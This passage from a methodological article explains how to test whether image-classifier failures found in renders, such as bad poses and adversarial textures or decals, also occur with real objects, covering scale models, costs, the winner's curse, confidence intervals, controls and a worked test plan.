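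An overlay shows some rotations much better than others. Suppose the tip of the mug's handle is 6 cm from the mug's centre line. If the handle points at the camera, turning the mug by 8° moves the tip 8 mm sideways, which is easy to see. If the handle points to one side, the same turn moves the tip sideways by only 0.6 mm, or about a third of a pixel in the 300-pixel picture, because nearly all the movement is towards or away from the camera.

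Khargonkar and colleagues made the task easier by using only stable poses, in which an object rests on a flat surface without support. A search over all rotations will mostly return unstable poses. A mug tipped by 30° needs wire or putty to hold it, and that support has to be hidden from the camera or included in the render.

#### Turntables, robot arms and markers

A turntable controls yaw well but doesn't help with pitch or roll. The one that carried the model Chevrolet turned once in about 28 seconds, so a camera filming at 30 frames per second captured a frame every 0.43°. The tester still has to match each frame to an angle, and a half-second error in the starting time would shift every angle by about 6°.

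A robot arm can repeat a movement, but the object may slip in the gripper or land in the wrong pose. In *Reactive Correction of Object Placement Errors for Robotic Arrangement Tasks* (2023), an arm placed 5 cm cubes on a table while a calibrated overhead camera measured how far each one was from its planned position. This measure leaves out rotation, so a cube in the right place but turned by 10° would have zero error. An arm that lets go of the object is also limited to stable poses.

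Printed markers are square patterns from which software can calculate a camera's position and tilt. *VLA-REPLICA* uses one beside the robot arm to check the camera after a first alignment by overlay. The 0.87-pixel error in the simulator suggests how accurate markers can be when everything else is perfect. Real markers also have to be assembled correctly, and in the roof decal test they were assembled incorrectly. Markers make a scene look unnatural, as Khargonkar and colleagues point out, and a classifier might respond to them unless the tester crops them out.

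It is hard to find figures for how accurately, in degrees, any of these methods positions a household object. A tester can estimate this roughly by removing the mug and putting it back five or ten times, photographing it each time, and comparing the photographs. If the classifier's label changes between attempts, the pose is too close to a decision boundary for a single photograph to be conclusive.

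### What printing and photographing do to ordinary pictures

Lomnitz and colleagues measured how much printing and photographing unaltered pictures reduced classifiers' accuracy. They printed randomly chosen ImageNet photographs on a standard colour laser printer, 300 at 5 inches square and 400 at 1.5 inches square. They then photographed the prints with a phone from different angles, under light of varying colour and brightness. The table gives the percentage that each classifier labelled correctly.

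| Classifier | Original files | 5-inch prints | 1.5-inch prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 48.3 | 26.5 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2 | 36.0 | 21.5 |

The classifiers' accuracy was 15 to 22 percentage points lower on the larger prints than on the original files, and 34 to 43 points lower on the smaller prints. The comparison is slightly inexact because the figures for the original files cover ImageNet's whole validation set, not just the printed pictures. Each figure for the prints has a sampling error of 4 to 6 points either way, too little to explain the losses.

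Size probably matters because small prints lose detail. A classifier whose input is 224 pixels wide needs about 150 distinct points of colour per inch from a 1.5-inch print, but only about 45 per inch from a 5-inch one.

The researchers also trained a network to straighten the photographs and correct their colours. It recovered about half of the lost accuracy on pictures distorted only on a computer, but just 2 to 4 points, at most a sixth of the loss, on the photographed prints. They suggest adding blur to the training pictures, because those pictures lacked the blur that printing causes.

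These percentages show that a classifier can fail on a print for reasons unrelated to the pose or any added pattern. They don't apply directly to a 3D print, which has a curved surface and a different kind of ink. Testing a failure on the real object instead of a print avoids this loss.

### Why a small model can stand in for a large object

Nobody can easily hang a school bus upside down in a studio, but a toy bus is no trouble. For an ideal camera, the formula that gave the camera's distance in the roof-decal test can be rearranged to give an object's length in the picture:

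*L*px = *f* · *L* / *d*

An object's length in a photograph is *fL*/*d* pixels, where *L* is its real length, *d* is its distance from the camera, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. Dividing both *L* and *d* by 40 leaves the result unchanged. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a car 4.5 metres long and 40 metres away is 3,000 × 4.5 / 40 ≈ 338 pixels long. A 1:40 model of the car is 11.25 cm long, and from one metre away it is also about 338 pixels long.

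The same argument applies to every point on the car, so the perspective is right as well as the size. Angles don't change with scale, so an 8° error in tilt is as serious on the model as on the real car. Errors in distance, however, are multiplied by the scale factor, so putting the camera 1 cm too close to a 1:40 model is like putting it 40 cm too close to the real car.

Several things don't shrink with the model:

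- **Focus.** At close range, the depth that a lens keeps sharp shrinks roughly with the square of the distance. Halving the size of the model and its distance therefore leaves only half as much sharp depth relative to the model, and its far end may blur.
- **Surface grain.** A printed dot 0.1 mm across on a 1:40 model corresponds to a 4 mm dot on a real car. Paint and plastic also reflect light differently from full-size bodywork.
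- **Outdoor conditions.** A metre of indoor air has no haze, and a lamp close to the model may light one end more strongly than the other. A camera on a stand doesn't shake like one on a drone.

Correct geometry may be enough for one model but not for another. Shrestha and colleagues photographed die-cast vehicles, and RetinaNet gave the undecorated ones a score of at least 0.95 in 20 of 24 photographs. The segmentation model did much worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the overlap between its outline and the true one was 0.49 to 0.81 in the most distant photographs and at most 0.02 in the closest.

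Distance can't fully explain this, because one vehicle had overlaps of only 0.23 and 0.01 at distances equivalent to altitudes of 45 and 36 metres, well within the range of the renders.

### Money and time

Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to render a scene with a detailed background. They spread the work over many processors and produced around 100 pictures a second, which implies about 1,500 renders in progress at once. Rendering all 80 scenes in the studio test in parallel would take about 15 seconds. Photographing them required placing an object by hand 80 times, ten times for each object.

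Rendering also makes it quicker to follow up on a guess. One researcher went from suspecting that the mug's contents affected how the classifier labeled it to a finished chart in less than a day. With a real mug, someone would have had to mix each combination of water, milk and coffee and photograph it from every viewpoint.

The equipment for a physical test can be inexpensive. *VLA-REPLICA* reports a total cost of about $1,050 for its setup, including roughly $200 for the robot arm, $425 for a depth camera, $153 for the light box and $216 for a set of objects. Someone who had never seen the setup built it within an hour. A tester who only needs photographs can use a phone instead of the arm and depth camera.

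Documented prices for full-colour 3D printing are harder to find, so any budget has to assume one. The table covers 20 objects in 10 poses each. It assumes $15 for a real object, $50 for a print, 10 minutes to place and photograph each scene, and $30 an hour for the work. Only the light box price is not an assumption.

| | Real objects | Altered prints | Altered prints and control prints |
|---|---|---|---|
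| Light box | $153 | $153 | $153 |
| Objects | $300 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Photographs | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Hours of work | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Cost of work | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $1,453 | $2,153 | $4,153 |

On these assumptions, placing real objects costs more than twice as much as buying the objects and the light box. If prints cost $100 each, the total rises to $3,153 without controls and $6,153 with them. The budget leaves out scanning, which real objects need unless they come with a 3D model, and the hours spent correcting scans by hand. Rendering the 200 scenes at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes on a single processor.

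Video is much faster. At the pace of the TT3D test, filming 20 objects for 20 seconds against each of three backgrounds would take 20 minutes, plus the time to change the scenes. But nobody sets the pose of each frame, so the frames have no matching renders unless someone works out the camera's position afterwards. Video is therefore better suited to searching for a broad region of bad viewpoints, as ViewFool does, than to testing one exact tilt.

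### A second renderer as a first filter

Before paying for prints, a tester can check the failures in a second renderer, as the TT3D team did. *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2021) tried this with two very different renderers. The textures of ten objects were altered in PyTorch3D, which has a simple lighting model, and the objects were then moved to SAILenv, a virtual environment built on the Unity game engine. Unity also accounts for how metallic or smooth a surface is.

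They rendered each object from 60 viewpoints and measured the share of the classifier's original accuracy that the alteration removed:

accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a classifier was right on 50 of the 60 views before the alteration and on 20 after it, the drop is 30/50, or 60%. The table gives the average drop for three limits on how strongly the texture could change.

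| Classifier and renderer | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.10 | Limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, PyTorch3D | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| MobileNetV2, SAILenv | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Inception-v3, PyTorch3D | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Inception-v3, SAILenv | 31% | 38% | 38% |

For Inception-v3, well over half of the effect disappeared without any printing or photography. Raising the limit on the change from 0.10 to 0.50 didn't help in SAILenv. These are averages, and the results varied widely between objects. At the lowest limit, Inception-v3 lost all of its accuracy on one object in both renderers, while another became slightly easier to recognise in SAILenv after the alteration.

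Some of the loss may come from converting the objects between file formats. The experiment also provides little evidence about found failures, which don't depend on fine patterns. The closest comparison for those is ViewFool's digital test, where most of ResNet-50's failures on NeRF renders also occurred on renders of the original objects. A second renderer would probably remove fewer failures caused by pose than failures caused by texture.

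A second renderer can't reveal errors that both programs share. If a scan makes the mug's handle too thick, it will be too thick in both renders. Reflections that the scanner recorded as paint will also appear in both. Neither render includes the printer's colour errors, mistakes in placing the mug or the phone's image processing, unless someone adds them.

Filtering failures with a second renderer also changes what a later physical test measures. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, 60 of them persist in the second renderer, and 45 of those 60 reappear in photographs. The reappearance rate is 75% for failures that passed the filter. For the original 100 it could be from 45% to 85%, because nobody photographed the other 40. Photographing a random ten of those 40 would narrow the range and show whether the filter discarded failures that reappear in photographs.

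## Controls and sample sizes for a physical test

Reappearance rates can differ widely between a classifier that often fails and one that rarely does, even when the renderers are equally accurate.

### Why rare failures reappear less often

Suppose rendering errors change the outcome for 5% of poses, so that the classifier gets the render wrong and the photograph right, or the reverse. If the classifier would mislabel photographs of 100 poses out of 1,000, 95 of those poses also fail as renders, as do 45 of the other 900. The search therefore finds 140 rendered failures, of which 95 (68%) reappear in photographs. If only 20 poses fail in photographs, the search finds 19 of them along with 49 false alarms, and the share that reappears drops to 28%.

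With *p* for the share of poses that truly fail and *e* for the share of outcomes that the renderer flips, the reappearance rate is

*p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*]

It is exactly one half when *p* equals *e*.

| Poses that truly fail, out of 1,000 | Rendered failures (5% flipped) | Reappear | Reappearance rate | Rate if the renderer flips 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% | 85% |
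| 100 | 140 | 95 | 68% | 39% |
| 20 | 68 | 19 | 28% | 10% |

A renderer with a 15% error rate would produce the 85% agreement in the 3DB studio, where half the renders were failures by design. If the classifier truly failed on only 2% of poses, the same renderer would produce almost nine false alarms for each real failure it showed. A reappearance rate measured on an old classifier is therefore likely to be too high for a newer one that seldom fails.

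Failures that are rare in simulation can occur often in physical tests of the same cases if the simulator is accurate enough. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. The researchers took two of those failing cases to a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, and ran each four times. Five of the eight runs were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. They also did 15 runs of five cases that had been safe in simulation, and 14 were safe.

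If five eighths of all the simulated failures were real, only about ten of the simulator's 1,294 tests gave false alarms. Two cases are weak evidence for such a low rate, especially as both came from the main cluster of failures, where false alarms are probably less likely than among isolated failures.

### Why the worst renders look milder in photographs

A search keeps extreme results, which are partly due to luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain this with coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. If you flip a large pile of fair coins ten times each, a few will land heads every time, and you can't tell them from rigged coins without flipping them again.

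Engstrom and colleagues found this effect in ImageNet-v2, a new test set meant to match the difficulty of ImageNet's pictures. Its makers had estimated difficulty from the answers of a small number of people, so some pictures seemed easier by chance than they really were. Classifiers scored 11.7 percentage points lower on the new set, but only 3.6 points of that drop remained unexplained after Engstrom and colleagues measured difficulty again and corrected for these chance errors.

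Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a general method for correcting the interval around the best of many candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know.

For rendered failures, suppose each pose has a score that is positive when the classifier prefers a wrong label. Scores on photographs average −2, with a standard deviation of 1, and rendering adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess for a photograph's score is

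−2 + [1² / (1² + 0.75²)] × (render's score + 2)

The fraction in brackets is 0.64. If a render scores 2, its photograph should score about 0.56, which is still a failure but a much milder one. If a render scores 0.5, its photograph should score −0.4, which means the classifier gets the photograph right. Allowing for the remaining spread, about 82% of the renders that score 2 would fail again when photographed, compared with 25% of those that score 0.5. A tester who photographs only the worst renders will therefore overestimate how often failures in general reappear.

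This calculation assumes that rendering errors are about the same size everywhere, but an optimiser may instead select cases where they are unusually large. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate overall but its top-ranked option has no value. Something similar may have happened when Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs, since the most confident failures from the iterative methods disappeared more often than the others.

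The simplest protection is to choose poses at random. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots, running real trials in a random subset of the simulated environments and using the pairs to correct the simulated average. For a classifier, the estimate would be

failure rate of all renders + average of (photograph fails − render fails) over the pairs

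If 14% of 1,000 renders fail, and in 100 random pairs the photographs fail 4 percentage points less often than the renders, the estimated failure rate for photographs is 10%. With the 5% renderer, this estimate has a standard error about a quarter smaller than an estimate from the 100 photographs alone.

### How precise a percentage is

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for an observed proportion *p* in *n* independent trials is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This formula is unreliable for small samples. For example, if the classifier misclassifies all five photographs of an object, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

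The Wilson interval avoids this by, in effect, adding about four imaginary trials, half of them successes:

[*np* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For five out of five, Wilson's interval runs from 57% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated both Wilson's interval and the textbook one. With fewer than 50 trials and a high true rate, the textbook interval often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes only 60%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a smaller shortfall at 100 trials, where the textbook interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They also recommend Wilson's interval.

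The table applies the Wilson formula to several results, treating every trial as independent.

| Result | Count | 95% interval | What the trials cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle labelled "rifle" | 82 of 100 | 73% to 88% | One print |
| Baseball labelled "espresso" | 59 of 100 | 49% to 68% | One print |
| Render and photograph agree in the 3DB studio | 68 of 80 | 76% to 91% | Eight objects |
| Printed shapes that still misled PointNet | 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% | Fifteen shapes |
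| Unsafe track runs of failing driving tests | 5 of 8 | 31% to 86% | Two test cases |

The turtle's interval is narrow, but it applies only to other photographs of the same turtle taken in the same way. PointNet's interval is more than twice as wide but is better evidence about shapes that nobody has printed.

Someone planning a test can choose the number of trials based on the precision they want. According to Anglin, if the true rate is about 80%, an interval of ±10 percentage points needs about 60 independent trials, and one of ±5 points needs about 245.

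### Why more photographs don't replace more prints

Photographs of one print tend to succeed or fail together because they share its texture, its printing errors and its shape. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between objects. It is 0 if every print is equally likely to fool the classifier and 1 if each print either always works or never does. With *m* prints and *B* photographs of each, the total is worth

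*mB* / [1 + ρ(*B* − 1)]

independent photographs.

Athalye and colleagues, who made the turtle, didn't print enough objects to estimate ρ, but their simulations allow a rough estimate. Success rates for 200 simulated textures had a mean of 83.4% and a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Sampling error accounts for very little of that spread, so ρ is about one third (0.217² / (0.834 × 0.166) = 0.34). The table assumes that prints vary as much as those textures did.

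| Prints | Photographs of each | Total | Worth, in independent photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 43 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 29 |

For ten prints, the effective sample size cannot exceed *m*/ρ, or 30, however long someone films them. The 6,000 frames behind each TT3D percentage came from ten objects, so they may provide about as much information as 30 photographs of 30 different objects.

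A small number of prints also makes it hard to estimate how much prints differ. To correct for this, Anglin lowers the test's effective number of independent photographs by multiplying it by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* comes from the *t* distribution and grows as the number of prints shrinks. The value of *t* is 2.26 for ten prints, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. It is undefined for one print, because a single print provides no information about differences between prints.

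Resampling methods have the same limit. Shrestha and colleagues calculated intervals for their rendered decals by repeatedly drawing three vehicles at random, with replacement, from the three in their test set. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times, so a 95% interval can exclude zero only if the effect appears on each vehicle separately.

### What zero successes can rule out

If a decal's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to a chosen level α, usually 5%:

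(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, so *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this kind of expression for medical trials with no adverse events because it works for any α, while the common shortcut 3/*n* works only for α = 5%.

The decal session had no successes in 21 usable pairs, so its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133, just above the simulated rate of 0.121. If the printed decal worked as often as the simulated one, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time. Twenty-four independent trials without a success would have lowered the bound to 0.117 and excluded the simulated rate.

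Planning for exactly 24 would be risky because a single success would raise the bound to about 0.18. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs about 100 pairs.

The 21 pairs were not independent either. They came from seven poses of two model vehicles, an average of three pairs per pose. If the pairs from one pose always gave the same result, the test would have only seven independent trials and the bound would be 0.35. If the correlation within a pose, ρ, were 0.5, the pairs would be equivalent to 10.5 independent trials and the bound would be about 0.25. To exclude 0.121 without assuming anything about ρ, the researchers would have needed 24 separate poses, and more vehicles if the results were to apply beyond those two.

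A single pose can produce most of an average effect, as it did for RetinaNet's confidence scores on these photographs. The decal lowered the score by 0.024 on average, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. But the average drop was 0.150 in one pose and no more than 0.012 in any of the other six. Without that one pose, the average drop was 0.003.

### What each control rules out

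A physical failure has several possible causes besides the one a tester is interested in, and no single control removes them all.

| Control | What the tester photographs | Explanation it removes | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered print | The same object from the same printer, with its original texture | The classifier can't recognise the print at all | Made |
| Unoptimised design of equal size | A plain, random or ordinary pattern in the same place | Anything that covered that much of the object would have the same effect | Made |
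| Correctly classified pose | The same object in a pose whose render passed | The classifier fails on this object, room or camera in every pose | Found |
| Repeat photograph | The same scene again | The wrong label was a one-off | Both |

The choice of unoptimised control design can change the conclusion. In the renders by Shrestha and colleagues, the optimised decal hid vehicles from the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 in 12.7% of cases. The ordinary cargo marking they used as a control hid them in 0.1%, but a plain grey square of the same size hid them in 8.2%. The optimisation therefore seems to add either 12.6 or 4.5 percentage points, depending on the control. Using two or three different control designs is safer than using one.

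*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical patch tests as unsystematic and displays its own patches on a screen. The screen makes it easy to swap designs without moving anything, but it leaves out the effects of ink and paper. The controls are a blank black screen and a patch of random noise.

Repeat photographs matter because a classifier can give different labels to photographs of the same unchanged scene. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, the researchers photographed a water bottle twice within seconds, without touching the phone. MobileNetV2, a small classifier for phones, labelled one picture "bubble" and the other "water bottle". If each photograph has a 10% chance of a random wrong label, requiring at least two wrong labels out of three to count a failure reduces the risk of a false count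 to 2.8%, provided the errors are independent.

In the driving tests, where conditions are harder to control, repeated runs of the same case gave different results. One of the two failing cases was unsafe in two of its four track runs, and the other in three. With only one run of each, Fremont and colleagues could have reported a reappearance rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

### A comparison that isolates the cause

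Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, used a well-matched comparison in a test with 3D-printed objects. A robot simulator stores two shapes for each object, a detailed one for drawing it and a simpler one for calculating contact. The researchers altered only the contact shape, then trained a program in the simulator to control a robot arm. The program learned to grasp the false shape, so it did well in simulation but should fail on a real object.

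Any program can fail when it moves from a simulator to a real arm. To separate such failures from those caused by training on the false shape, Xu and colleagues also trained a program on the correct shape. They printed a sugar box, a mustard bottle and a mug in their true shapes and tested both programs on the same prints. They ran each program three times in the same 20 positions per object, for a total of 360 trials.

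| Object | Success, trained on the correct shape | Success, trained on the false shape | Difference (points) | Difference predicted in simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar box | 100% | 10% | 90 | 83 |
| Mustard bottle | 85% | 15% | 70 | 58 |
| Mug | 95% | 70% | 25 | 22 |
| Average | 93% | 32% | 62 | 54 |

Poor prints or a badly calibrated arm can't explain most of the 68% failure rate, because the correctly trained program was subject to the same problems and failed only 7% of the time. The false shape must account for nearly all of the difference.

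The researchers also removed some sources of error. They placed each object at a known position instead of having the robot find it with a camera. This makes the cause clearer, but a robot that had to find the objects itself would probably fail more often with either program.

The three repeats gave the same result in 116 of the 120 combinations of program, object and position, so the second and third trials added very little information, and testing more objects would have added more. The differences of 90, 70 and 25 points clearly show an effect on these three prints, but three objects are too few to show much about others. The 95% interval for the average difference, using the *t* value of 4.30 for three objects instead of 1.96, is 62 points plus or minus 83.

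### A plan for one test

The following plan tests whether failures found by a pose search also occur with real objects. It needs no prints, so its controls are correctly classified poses and repeat photographs.

1. **Objects.** Choose 30 household objects that have 3D models and a matching ImageNet class, and write down which labels count as correct. Photograph each object upright, and replace any that the classifier gets wrong even then.
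2. **Poses.** Render each object in 1,000 random views, using only positions in which it can rest without support. From each object's renders, draw two failures and two passes at random, ignoring the classifier's confidence.
3. **Photographs.** Rebuild the 120 scenes in a light box, in random order, with someone who doesn't know which renders failed. Photograph each scene, remove the object, put it back and photograph it again. If one label is right and the other wrong, a third attempt decides.
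4. **Pass criterion.** Before taking any photographs, commit to two conditions. At least 42 of the 60 rendered failures must reappear, and failing poses must produce more errors than passing poses, with a 95% interval for the average difference per object that excludes zero.

The threshold of 42 is the smallest count that puts the reappearance rate above 50% with 95% confidence, even in the worst case for clustering, where an object's two failing poses always give the same result. The 60 scenes then count as only 30 independent ones, or 27.6 after Anglin's correction for the number of objects. At that effective sample size, the Wilson interval for 42 of 60 starts at 51%, while the interval for 41 starts just below 50%.

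If ρ is one third, a classifier with a true reappearance rate of 75% would meet the first condition about 80% of the time. A classifier with a true rate of 60% would meet it about 10% of the time, so missing the threshold would not show that most failures are false alarms.

Suppose the classifier mislabels photographs of 45 of the 60 failing poses and 6 of the 60 passing poses. The reappearance rate is then 75%, the baseline is 10% and the average difference is 65 percentage points. If the differences for individual objects have a standard deviation of 43 points, the interval is 65 ± 16 points, and the result meets both conditions.

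The passing poses also give an estimate of how often the renders miss a failure. If none of the 60 failed in photographs, the miss rate would be below 9.5% by the formula for zero successes, counting each object once.

At the prices assumed earlier, the 240 planned photographs would take 40 hours and cost $1,200 in labour. The objects would cost $450 and the light box $153, for a total of about $1,800, plus any third attempts and scanning. The tester should report the share of all 30,000 renders that failed alongside the reappearance rate, because the reappearance rate depends on that share.
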